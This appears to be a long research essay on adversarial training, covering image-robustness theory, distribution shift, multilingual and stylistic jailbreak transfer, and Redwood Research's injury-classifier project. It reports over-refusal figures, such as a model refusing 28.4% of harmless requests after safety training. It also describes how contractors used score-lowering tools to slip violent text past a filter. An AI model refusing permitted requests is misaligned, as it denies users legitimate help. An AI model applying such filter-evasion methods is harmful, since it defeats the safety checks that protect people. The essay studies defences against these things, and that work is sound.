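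When d is 10,000 and σ is 5, a classifier trained on a single picture has weights that are mostly noise. It still labels over 99.9% of new pictures correctly, because the noise differs from one value to the next and largely cancels when the classifier adds up all 10,000. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 prevents this cancelling by moving every value against its weight, including weights that are nothing but noise. The classifier then gets almost every picture wrong. With ten training pictures, the weights are less noisy, and accuracy under the same attack is above 99%.

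In general, the useful signal adds up to about d, and the attack subtracts about 0.8·ε·d·σ/√n when the weights are noisy, so the classifier needs n, the number of training pictures, to exceed roughly 0.64·ε²σ² to resist the attack. If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one picture is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed to resist the attack grows with √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can reduce this number by much.

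Training longer on the same data can also reduce accuracy on attacked test pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this accuracy peaked partway through training and then fell, while accuracy on attacked training pictures kept rising. Stopping at the peak helped about as much as many of the improved methods published since 2017. Long training usually harms ordinary image classifiers much less.

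The method also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the experiment above, the error rate on these pictures rose from 4.8% to 12.7%. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) offered one explanation in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. They constructed a problem in which a single rule is best for both ordinary and attacked inputs, so accuracy on one doesn't conflict with accuracy on the other if the data is unlimited. With limited data, adversarial training still produced a less accurate rule. Adding unlabelled data removed most of the loss in accuracy.

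Better training can also reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Wang, Mo and colleagues trained one copy of a network on ordinary pictures and another on attacked ones, and repeatedly averaged the two copies' parameters. Their larger network reached 91.0% on unaltered pictures and 52.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.3% and 46.1% for plain adversarial training. Both figures improved, so at least part of the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from how the network learns.

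These results complicate the case for spending a labelling budget on worst-case data. A worst-case objective can require many more examples than an average-case one, even if the deployment data is distributed exactly like the training data.

### Attacks of another kind

The guarantee for S holds only within S. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 0.3 used in training. The network's first layer had learned to treat each pixel as either dark or light, with cut-offs apparently tuned to changes of exactly 0.3. On CIFAR-10, where the network could not rely on such cut-offs, accuracy declined more gradually.

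They also attacked the MNIST network with changes limited by their ℓ₂ length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Projected gradient descent failed even when it could make changes large enough to alter what digit a person would see, because the cut-offs in the first layer hid the gradient that the search follows. An attack that needed no gradients showed that the network was much more fragile than this failure suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

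The sets for the two kinds of attack overlap, but neither contains the other. Wang, Mo and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 per value for ℓ∞ attacks and a length of 128/255 for ℓ₂ attacks. An ℓ₂ attacker can change a single value by half its range, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a length of about 443/255, more than three times the ℓ₂ limit.

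Training on one kind of attack gave some protection against the other. A small network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks classified 57.0% of pictures correctly under ℓ₂ attacks. Training on both kinds raised this to 61.3% but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 44.4% to 39.5%. Averaging the parameters of separately trained copies avoided this trade-off, giving 65.1% accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks and 46.2% under ℓ∞ attacks.

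Both attacks make small changes to individual pixel values. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left looks trivial to a person but can change a large share of its values by far more than either limit allows, so neither guarantee covers it. A developer who wants protection against shifts has to add them to S.

### From changed pictures to changed populations

Premise 4 also has to hold for a different population of inputs, and distributionally robust optimisation makes that demand precise. Instead of letting an attacker change single pictures, it lets the attacker replace the whole population:

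min_θ sup_{P∈𝒫} E_P [ ℓ(θ; Z) ].

Here Z is a labelled picture, ℓ is the loss, and 𝒫 is a set of populations near the training population P₀. "Sup" means the maximum, or the limit the loss approaches if there is no exact maximum.

Sinha and colleagues measured nearness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one population into another. If each picture's movement is counted as the square of the distance it moves, an attacker limited to an average of ρ = 0.01 could move every picture by 0.1 or move 1% of them by 1. This is more flexible than the min-max objective's fixed limit for each picture, because the attacker can concentrate on the pictures where the model is weakest.

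Searching over populations directly is impractical, so Sinha and colleagues charge the attacker a price γ for movement. The worst result for a picture z₀ is then

φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup_z [ ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, z₀) ],

where c is the cost of moving z₀ to z. For any price, the expected loss on every population within distance ρ is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ over P₀. If γ is 10, ρ is 0.01 and the average is 0.3, for example, no population in the set can have an expected loss above 0.4. In practice the developer has only a sample from P₀ and must add an allowance for that.

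Such a certificate covers populations that nobody has sampled, as premise 4 requires. But the method is reliable only when the penalty for changing the training examples is high enough to make the inner search easy, and a high penalty keeps the attacker's examples close to the training data. The network also has to be smooth, which excludes the most common type of unit. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. The certificate would cover a new camera if its pictures were within ρ of the old ones, but a developer could not check that without pictures from the new camera.

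Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, proved a related result for any model whose loss changes little when its inputs do, however the developer trained it. Suppose that changing the values of a training picture by up to 2r changes the loss by at most η on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − κ, the worst expected loss on populations within distance r differs from the training loss by at most

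η + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/κ) ] / n ),

where M is the highest possible loss, d is the number of values in a picture, D is the largest total difference between two pictures, and n is the number of training pictures.

The first term supports the hope, since it means that robustness to small changes limits the damage from a small shift in population. The second term is far too large to be useful for real pictures. Even if no two CIFAR-10 pictures differed by more than a tenth of the range per value on average, the exponent would be over 600,000 for r = 8/255, and no dataset could be large enough to bring the bound below M. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect some benefit than as an estimate of how much. Yi and colleagues also state that it does not apply to distant populations, such as cartoons for a model trained on photographs.

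### Blur, fog and other cameras

Experiments on artificially corrupted images gave better results than that bound guaranteed. Yi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test images. The table shows accuracy in percent at the highest severity of corruption.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ℓ₂ | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ |
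|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| Random noise (Gaussian) | 34.8 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
| Blur as if through glass | 49.0 | 71.3 | 77.1 |
| Pixelation | 42.9 | 79.8 | 86.0 |
| Brightness | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.2 |
| Fog | 67.0 | 51.1 | 41.0 |
| Low contrast | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 57.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 |

An average gain of 16 points is large, and the networks had never seen any of these corruptions, but the effect depends heavily on the type of corruption. Adversarial training helped with noise and pixelation, which resemble the small, scattered changes used in training. It did serious damage with fog and low contrast, which alter the whole picture in a coordinated way. Perhaps a network trained to ignore small differences between pixels has little left to use when low contrast makes all the differences small. Yi and colleagues suspected that these corruptions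 in effect rescale the adversarial change.

They also found that strengthening the attack with a larger perturbation set raised accuracy on corrupted pictures at first and then lowered it, because the loss of ordinary accuracy eventually outweighed the added robustness. To find the best size, a developer would need examples of the expected shift, and no such examples exist for unfamiliar shifts.

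Little of the benefit lasted through later training. Yi and colleagues trained some networks on ImageNet, with or without attacks, and then trained them normally on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on corrupted pictures was 70.7% for networks trained on ImageNet with attacks and 69.7% for those trained on it without attacks.

More recent figures confirm that a network can resist attacks better than another yet do worse on corrupted pictures. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested a dozen existing methods on CIFAR-10-C in 2025. The small network trained with the plain method got 75.2% of the corrupted pictures right. A method called MSD, designed to resist several kinds of attack at once, did slightly better than the plain method under both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks but scored only 45.8% on the corruptions. The gap may be partly due to how the researchers ran the models, and simply training on both kinds of attack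 scored 74.0%. The averaged networks did best, with up to 77.8%, and also kept the most accuracy on ordinary pictures. The comparison included no normally trained network, so it cannot show how much adversarial training itself contributed.

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, tried to cover more distant populations by measuring the distance between pictures using the activity in the network's last hidden layer instead of pixel values. Two pictures are then close if the network represents them similarly, even if one is in colour and the other in grey. Their method repeatedly searched for harder versions of the training pictures that were close to the originals by this measure, and added them to the training set.

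Volpi and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on digits from four other sources, averaging over ten runs. Accuracy improved on photographs of house numbers, digits over coloured backgrounds and computer-generated digits, but fell on scanned postcodes, which look much like MNIST. They thought searching for the worst case had prepared the network for data very different from MNIST at the expense of similar data.

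In a second experiment, they trained networks to label the parts of simulated street scenes and tested them in other places and conditions. The method usually helped, and it always gave a significant improvement when all the training pictures showed night scenes, which fitted an ordinary network to dark conditions. This is the most encouraging evidence for premise 4 in this group of experiments, because the new scenes differed from the training scenes in more than scattered pixels.

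Volpi et al. and Yi et al. compared their methods mainly with ordinary training rather than with training on randomly altered pictures, so the gains could come partly from adding variation of any kind.

Corruptions made by a computer are also not the same as a change of photographer or camera. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this difference in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Models with higher accuracy on the original test usually do better on new photographs too, so a raw score on the new photographs partly measures general quality. Taori and colleagues therefore used a measure they called effective robustness:

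effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy predicted from the original test.

The prediction comes from the trend among ordinary models. By this measure, models that resisted artificial changes usually had little or no advantage on naturally occurring ones. Training on larger and more varied image datasets sometimes helped. For a developer worried about real changes in deployment, these results matter more than the gains on CIFAR-10-C.

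### What small perturbations do to shortcuts

One reason for the mixed results is that small perturbations do not necessarily make shortcuts unreliable. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish water birds from land birds, and 95% of the training photographs show the bird against a matching background. A person trying to fool it would look for a photograph of a duck in a forest. An attacker limited to tiny pixel changes cannot replace a lake with a forest, so the background still predicts the label in the attacked photographs.

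Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simple model of this situation. Each picture has one reliable feature and one shortcut. The numbers m₁ and m₂ measure how easily a classifier can separate the classes by each, and τ is the relative weight it gives to the shortcut. Its accuracy is

Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) ),

with a plus sign for pictures on which the shortcut is right and a minus sign for the others. Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The next table uses this formula with m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, so that the shortcut is easier to see than the reliable feature.

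| Weight on the shortcut (τ) | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | 95:5 mix, as in training | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 50.0% | 94.0% | 73.2% |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on the training mix, but on an equal mix their accuracies differ by nearly 20 points. Whether adversarial training helps when the population changes therefore depends largely on whether it raises or lowers τ.

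Earlier work had found that adversarial training often moves τ up, towards the shortcut. Wang, Pan and Wang trained a linear classifier, attacked its training data, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. They found that when the shortcut was moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ attacks reduced reliance on it over a wide range of conditions. When the shortcut was right almost all the time, the attacks helped only if the reliable feature was easier to separate, and they increased reliance on the shortcut if the shortcut was easier. A rough intuition is that the attack blurs both features, and the second classifier then puts more weight on the one that is still clear.

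Ordinary adversarial training gave similar results on the same artificial data. The model is very simple, with linear classifiers and two features, but it shows that premise 2 can fail for perturbations. Perturbation attacks find thousands of failures, yet training on those failures can still strengthen a shortcut, especially when the shortcut is nearly perfect and easy to learn.

The analogy with image recognition therefore supports training on worst-case data when the developer can define the set of perturbations and search it well. It is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well outside that set, where results range from large gains on noise to large losses on fog. Nobody has defined a comparable set of changes to open-ended language that don't change the correct label, which is partly why some later methods perturb a model's internal representations instead of its text.

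## Where the analogy fails for open-ended language

The results for images depended on four conditions: a developer could state the set of allowed changes, every change in the set left the correct label unchanged, an algorithm could find something close to the worst change, and people agreed on the label. Open-ended language violates all four, to different degrees.

### Nobody can list the wordings

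The pixel set contains every picture in which no value differs from the original by more than 8/255, so a program can check whether a picture belongs without knowing what it shows. For the household chatbot, the corresponding set would contain every text that asks for the same poison recipe, including translations, hints, requests spread over several messages and the bedtime story. To decide whether a new text belongs, someone has to judge whether it asks for the recipe, which is the judgement the developer wants the filter to learn.

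Researchers therefore work with samples of wordings. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a test with 2,000 starting prompts and five paraphrases of each. The paraphrases must pass automatic checks, one of which combines the scores of three existing classifiers, so errors in those classifiers affect which wordings count as equivalent.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a much larger sample. They replaced the phrases that made a request harmful with labelled blanks, translated the resulting template, and had a language model fill the blanks in several ways. This turned 200 harmful requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including harmless versions. Even so, the result for one filling was a poor guide to the result for another. Templates that failed with some fillings but not others accounted for 60% to 100% of all unsafe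 answers, and testing one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could fail.

Checking the worst point in the pixel set covers the whole set, but a model can do well on most wordings of a text and still do terribly on another. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives an example from Llama Guard 3, a model that scores text for safety from 0 to 1. Paraphrases of a plain refusal scored above 0.95 on average, but on some prompts two refusals with the same meaning got scores more than 0.9 apart.

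### Small edits that change the label

Even if a developer settled for a simple rule, such as "change at most one word", the edit would sometimes change the correct label.

| Harmless | Harmful | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "You should call a doctor if he stops responding." | "You should not call a doctor if he stops responding." | One added word |
| "Two tablets every four hours is fine", to an adult with a headache | The same reply, to a parent asking about a baby | Only the question before it |
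| "How do I get rid of the rats in my cellar?" | "How do I get rid of the tenants in my cellar?" | One noun |

The two replies in the second row are identical, so the distance between them is zero by any measure based only on the reply. Translating a request into Latvian, by contrast, changes every word but not the label.

Wrong labels are especially harmful in worst-case training because the search tends to select them. In the min-max objective, every changed input keeps the label of the original. Suppose the original text advises calling a doctor and is labelled "acceptable", and the set of allowed changes includes adding one word. A good filter gives the version with "not" added a 99% probability of being harmful. Because that version is still labelled "acceptable", the filter's loss on it is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the filter also mistakenly gives a harmless variant a 60% probability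 of being harmful, its loss on that variant is only −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. The search selects the variant with the higher loss, so the developer trains the filter to accept advice not to call a doctor. Improving the filter makes this problem worse, because its loss rises on wrongly labelled examples and falls on correctly labelled ones.

The developer can try to control the label by building pairs of examples. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same template with harmful phrases for one set and harmless phrases for another, then asked safety experts to check samples in 11 languages. The experts accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often thought a softened or fictional version still read as harmful, or could be harmful in a particular situation. Even a deliberate attempt to cross the boundary therefore often left the example on the wrong side of it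 or close to it.

### Searching among discrete strings

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ strings of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴, which is too many for any computer to try.

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make the search hard. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to eight levels in either direction, there are about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions. Projected gradient descent can still search this set because a slightly altered picture is still a picture, so the search can move in small steps.

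Text can't be changed by a fraction of a word, so a gradient can mispredict the effect of replacing one word with another. Suppose a single number represents each word, and the current word is at 0.2. From there the loss rises with a slope of 1, peaks at 0.5, and then falls at the same rate. If the nearest alternative word is at 0.9, the gradient predicts that switching to it will raise the loss by 0.7. The loss actually falls by 0.1, because the switch skips over the peak, where there is no word. Gradients can still help the algorithm choose which swaps to try, but it has to test them to find out whether they work. The best combination of several swaps may also contain none that looks good alone.

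*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) measured how much such a search can miss. The classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. "You've seen them a million times" has 2,951 such variants, and no sentence in the test set has more than about 1.4 million, so the researchers could check every variant.

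After adversarial training, the classifier was right on 74.9% of sentences when the attacker used the same search as in training. When the researchers checked every variant, it was right on all of a sentence's variants for only 25.8% of sentences. The search had missed, for example, the typo "sern" for "seen", which changed a negative verdict to a positive one. When the attacker could instead replace up to three words with synonyms, no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, and the gap was small (76.8% against 74.6%).

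The typo experiment illustrates Christiano's worry that a search may stop finding failures while many remain, in a setting where the failures can be counted. Nobody can run the brute-force check for a chatbot, so when a developer's search stops finding failures, the developer cannot tell which of the two figures describes the model.

### Disagreement about the label

People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat, and a changed picture of a cat keeps its label. But a chatbot may answer a changed prompt with an entirely new reply, and someone has to judge the prompt and reply together. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports only weak agreement between labels for prompts and labels for whole exchanges, mostly because models often respond safely to malicious prompts.

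In the same project, two people and a language model each labelled 1,050 exchanges. All three agreed on 90% of them, but most of the exchanges were harmless, and disagreement was concentrated in the harmful class, which is the one that matters for safety. One person marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other 103, so they must have disagreed about at least 58, more than a third of those the first person considered harmful.

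Labellers also disagree more on hard examples. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people label borderline prompts taken from the errors of a strong safety classifier, so these prompts count as worst-case data here. The labellers' chance-corrected agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55 out of 1. Careful human relabelling still brought a modest gain. A classifier trained on the new labels reached an F1 score of 0.811 on held-out data, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels of the same prompts.

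Agreement can vary with the model being judged. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), a similar measure was about 0.82 for harm ratings of one model's outputs and 0.53 for another's. Language models also disagree when they replace people as labelers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that several models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. It cites earlier work in which people disagreed more than models did, and estimates that relabelling the dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

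Clear definitions can help a great deal. For *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers discussed and extended their definitions, chose some examples together, and then independently rated how harmful 1,000 replies to programming requests were. Their agreement was 0.95. This fourth condition is therefore the easiest to restore for a narrow task, if a small group can agree on the definitions in advance. However, the labels then reflect that group's standard, which users or other labelers may not share.

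### Where the set can be written down

If these conditions explain the difference between images and text, worst-case training should work for a language task that meets them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) provides such a task, classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, which people find fairly easy. An attacker could replace every word in a review with one from a fixed list of at most eight similar words. People in earlier work had judged that such substitutions usually preserved the label.

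The median review has about 10³¹ variants, so Jia and colleagues did not search for the worst one. They calculated a limit on how bad it could be, using a method called interval bound propagation. Take the two-word review "great film", and let one number represent each word:

| Original word | Its value | Values of the allowed substitutes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
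| film | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Suppose the classifier's score is 2x₁ − x₂, and a positive score means a positive review. The lowest possible score uses the bottom of the first interval and the top of the second, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. All nine versions of the review are therefore safe, although nobody has examined them one by one. In general, if each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, a weighted sum with weights wᵢ can be no lower than

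Σ_{wᵢ>0} wᵢlᵢ + Σ_{wᵢ<0} wᵢuᵢ.

Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the highest possible value. Each layer of a network computes many such sums and passes the results to the next, so the method turns one layer's intervals into the next layer's until it reaches the output. The work grows with the number of words rather than the number of combinations.

The intervals are safe but can be too wide. Suppose two units in the network both equal x₁, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero. The method treats the two units separately, however, and concludes only that the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Such slack accumulates from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues reduced it by including the bound in training:

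loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. The network then learns weights for which the intervals stay narrow.

For comparison, they trained other networks on ordinary reviews, either alone or with four randomly altered copies of each. The table gives results on 1,000 test reviews for one type of network.

| Training | Accuracy under an automated attack | Accuracy the bounds guarantee |
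|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy is somewhere between the two columns, which are less than one point apart for the network trained with bounds. Training on random substitutions helped somewhat, but even with up to 64 altered copies per review, it did not come close to matching that network. So when someone can write down the set of possible changes, training against the worst case beats training on random variants in language as well as in images. As in images, it also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, which fell from 89% to 81% for these reviews.

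Huang and colleagues had the same success with typos. Their version of the method raised accuracy under the exhaustive check from 25.8% to 73.1%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.0% for the adversarially trained network.

Defining the set of allowed changes took care even for single-word substitutions. Jia and colleagues considered treating all similar words as the same word, so that no substitution could make a difference. But when they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Small changes in meaning had added up along the chain. They therefore defined the allowed substitutes relative to the original word and did not let an attacker replace the same word twice.

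The method also has not scaled easily. Both teams used small networks, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that the intervals became too wide to be useful for BERT, a much deeper model. Its own approach reached a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB reviews, so better mathematics can relax that limit, though it cannot list every way to ask for poison. Jia and colleagues' guarantee does not even cover an inserted or deleted word, and they left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that generate text.

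### What no choice of training data can guarantee

Without a stated set, a developer has to rely on generalisation from the training population to whatever the chatbot meets after release. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed when a classifier trained on one population will do well on another. For any rule h in the class that the learner can choose from, they proved that

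err_new(h) ≤ err_train(h) + ½d + λ.

The two error rates are shares of the new and the training population. The quantity λ describes the best rule for both populations together:

λ = min_{h′} [ err_train(h′) + err_new(h′) ].

The quantity d measures how differently the two populations can make rules in the class disagree:

d = 2 · sup_{h₁,h₂} | P_train(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_new(h₁ ≠ h₂) |.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the rule with the lowest combined error. On the new population, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the new population than on the training population. On the training population, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If h errs on 2% of the training population, λ is 3% and ½d is 10%, then h errs on at most 15% of the new population.

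Worst-case data may help the learner find a rule with a lower training error, but it also moves the training population away from ordinary use, which can raise the bound's d term. Disagreement about harm raises λ, which no amount of data can reduce if the class of rules stays the same. Suppose the chatbot receives exactly the inputs it trained on, but its users disagree with the labelers about a tenth of those inputs. Every rule is then wrong on that tenth by one standard or the other, so λ is at least 10%.

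The bound is also relative. It is useful only if d and λ are small, and we cannot establish that from the training labels alone. Ben-David and colleagues note that an absolute limit on the error would need a stronger assumption, such as a specific relationship between the two populations.

Two standards of harm can agree on every input the developer labels and give opposite answers on every other input. Both standards produce the same training data and therefore the same trained model. On each input outside the training set, that model is right by one standard and wrong by the other, so by at least one of them it errs on half or more of those inputs. This holds whether the developer labelled random examples, boundary examples or the model's worst failures.

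People are confident that poisoning remains unacceptable in a language missing from the training data because of what they know about harm, and the developer needs the trained model to make the same judgement. Advocates of worst-case data therefore have to assume two things. The first is that some rule the model can learn is right about both the hard training cases and the inputs it will meet later. The second is that training on the hard cases will lead the model to that rule, not to another one that fits them equally well. A small λ would make the first assumption true, but the second depends on how the model represents its inputs and how training changes the model.

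### Whether pretraining supplies the missing link

Advocates could best reply that pretraining may make this assumption true. A model that has already read a vast amount of text may represent a request in much the same way internally whether it is worded plainly, politely or in Polish. If refusal depends on that shared representation, training on a few wordings could change the model's response to all of them, without anyone having to list the rest.

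*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell its test prompts from its training prompts almost perfectly, scoring 0.964 to 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. If the class of rules in Ben-David and colleagues' bound includes such a classifier, ½d is close to its maximum of 1, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Yet safety training transferred well. Prompts about malware and cyberattacks were only 2.1% of the training data, but the share of such prompts that received harmful answers fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. A bound that must hold for every rule in a large class can greatly overestimate the error of the rule that training finds.

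Translation offers a further test because it completely changes the surface of a request. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models whose refusal behaviour others had removed. They retrained copies on pairs of replies to harmful requests, always with the refusal as the preferred reply. One training set had 2,889 pairs in English, and another had 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The low-resource group contains Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

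| Model | Test languages | Before retraining | English only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | High-resource | 59.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | Low-resource | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion | High-resource | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 70 billion | Low-resource | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

Retraining on English examples alone removed most of the failures in other languages, which strongly supports the reply. But the larger model still failed more than ten times as often in low-resource languages after English-only training as after training in all 12 languages. Part of that difference may come from the amount of data, since the 12-language set was 12 times as large. The smaller model did better with English-only training than with all 12 languages, although it then often answered in the wrong language.

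Two features of the experiment make it easier than the problem a developer faces. Both models had received safety training before others removed its effects, so the English examples may have partly restored earlier behaviour. The test also used the same 14 categories of harm and ten styles of request as the training data, so only the language was new.

How well the training transferred also depended on the language used. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model only on English, it failed on 6.2% of Latvian requests, but when they trained it only on Latvian, it failed on 35% of English ones. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry inside models. Patterns associated with refusal carried over broadly from languages in which a model already refused reliably, but not from those in which it was badly aligned. So the shared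 representation seems to exist, but it is weaker for languages the model handles poorly.

Other results on held-out languages are mostly encouraging. *SEDATE* (2026) describes a change to a model's internal activity, chosen using some languages, that also improved safety in others with only a modest drop. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on data in 44 languages and found that safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training set. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports less consistent results from training only on high-resource languages. One model's attack success rate fell to 1.2% on a multilingual test, but another's was 5.9% on the same test and 23.4% on a second one. A developer who tried this training only on the first model would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the second.

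A low attack success rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples of good answers cut attack success from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised refusals of matching harmless requests from 2.7% to 28.4%. Further training on preferred and rejected replies lowered attack success to 2.9% and harmless-request refusals to 19.8%. For one of the Apertus models, the same two stages cut attack success from 10.3% to 1.4% and harmless-request refusals from 10.3% to 6.3%. The Apertus result is better evidence that a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while Olmo may have learned partly to refuse anything that resembles the training prompts.

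A change of style within one language can matter as much as a change of language. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 10,000 instructions that asked for lists or poems, plus 50 safety examples in one of several styles. Only the safety examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety. If the model had represented the request independently of its style, the other examples should have worked just as well. *Mood Matters* (2026) also found signs that the grammatical form of a request influences refusal separately from its meaning.

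*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) gives a formal account that fits these mixed results. It assumes that training on trick questions makes a model less sensitive to surface wording, and examines when this will carry over to safety prompts in unfamiliar forms. Its guarantee of transfer depends on how much the new variation in wording overlaps with the variation in the training data. Where the overlap is low, there is no guarantee, although the model may still do well for other reasons. Overlap is easy to define in a formal account of this kind, but a developer cannot measure it for wordings that nobody has thought of.

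Pretraining therefore makes the advocates' assumption partly true, mainly for familiar kinds of harm and for languages the model knows well. This strengthens the case for safety training in general more than the case for worst-case data. The experiments on languages and styles vary the form of the safety examples but not their difficulty, and every training set in Krasnodębska and colleagues' comparison consisted of adversarial requests. If a model represents different wordings alike, what it learns from a plain, randomly drawn request should also apply to the other wordings, so the developer has less reason to pay for hard examples.

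## A direct safety test: the injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research ran the most direct early test of the argument for worst-case data on open-ended language, a project Paul Christiano had proposed. Unlike the experiments on languages and styles, which varied the form of the safety examples, it varied their difficulty. The researchers trained several filters on the same number of labels, each with more of the ordinary examples replaced by ones that people or programs had produced to beat the filter, and then looked for failures.

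### The task and the filter

The system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not describe an injury. Ziegler and colleagues used injuries to represent the kind of catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause. They defined an injury as any harm to a person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. They also counted sentences that revealed an earlier injury to be worse than it had seemed. Labelers went by the most natural reading of the text, since these judgments could not be automated.

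A generator with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, proposed a sentence. A filter with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. When people compared sentences that the first filter had accepted with unfiltered ones, they preferred the accepted ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. That filter's threshold was 0.174%, meaning it blocked any sentence it rated as more likely than that to contain an injury.

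This threshold is extremely cautious. The filter blocked about a quarter of all harmless sentences, and because only 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury, roughly nine in ten of the sentences it blocked were harmless. This hardly reduced the quality of the stories, because a story can continue in many ways. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler told Filan that he expected such a strict threshold to reduce quality more on tasks that leave less freedom. A chatbot that has to state the correct dose of a medicine, for example, has far fewer acceptable replies.

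### Three kinds of attack

In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote both the story and its ending on a web page that displayed the filter's score. They could submit a text if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury.

In the second round, GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the contractors' texts. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter accepted and had people label them, which was quicker than having people write new texts. Only about a fifth of the labelled paraphrases contained an injury.

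In the third round, contractors started from an existing violent text and rewrote it with two tools. One highlighted the words likely to affect the classifier's score most. The other listed plausible replacements for any word the contractor clicked on, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractor then picked replacements that kept the injury, a judgment no algorithm could make reliably.

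In one recorded session, a text about searching a building for bodies initially scored 67%. Replacements and edits lowered the score to 6.6% after 15 minutes and 0.2% after 23 minutes. By then the text mentioned a hundred mummified bodies in a maze and had acquired stray capital letters and very odd phrasing.

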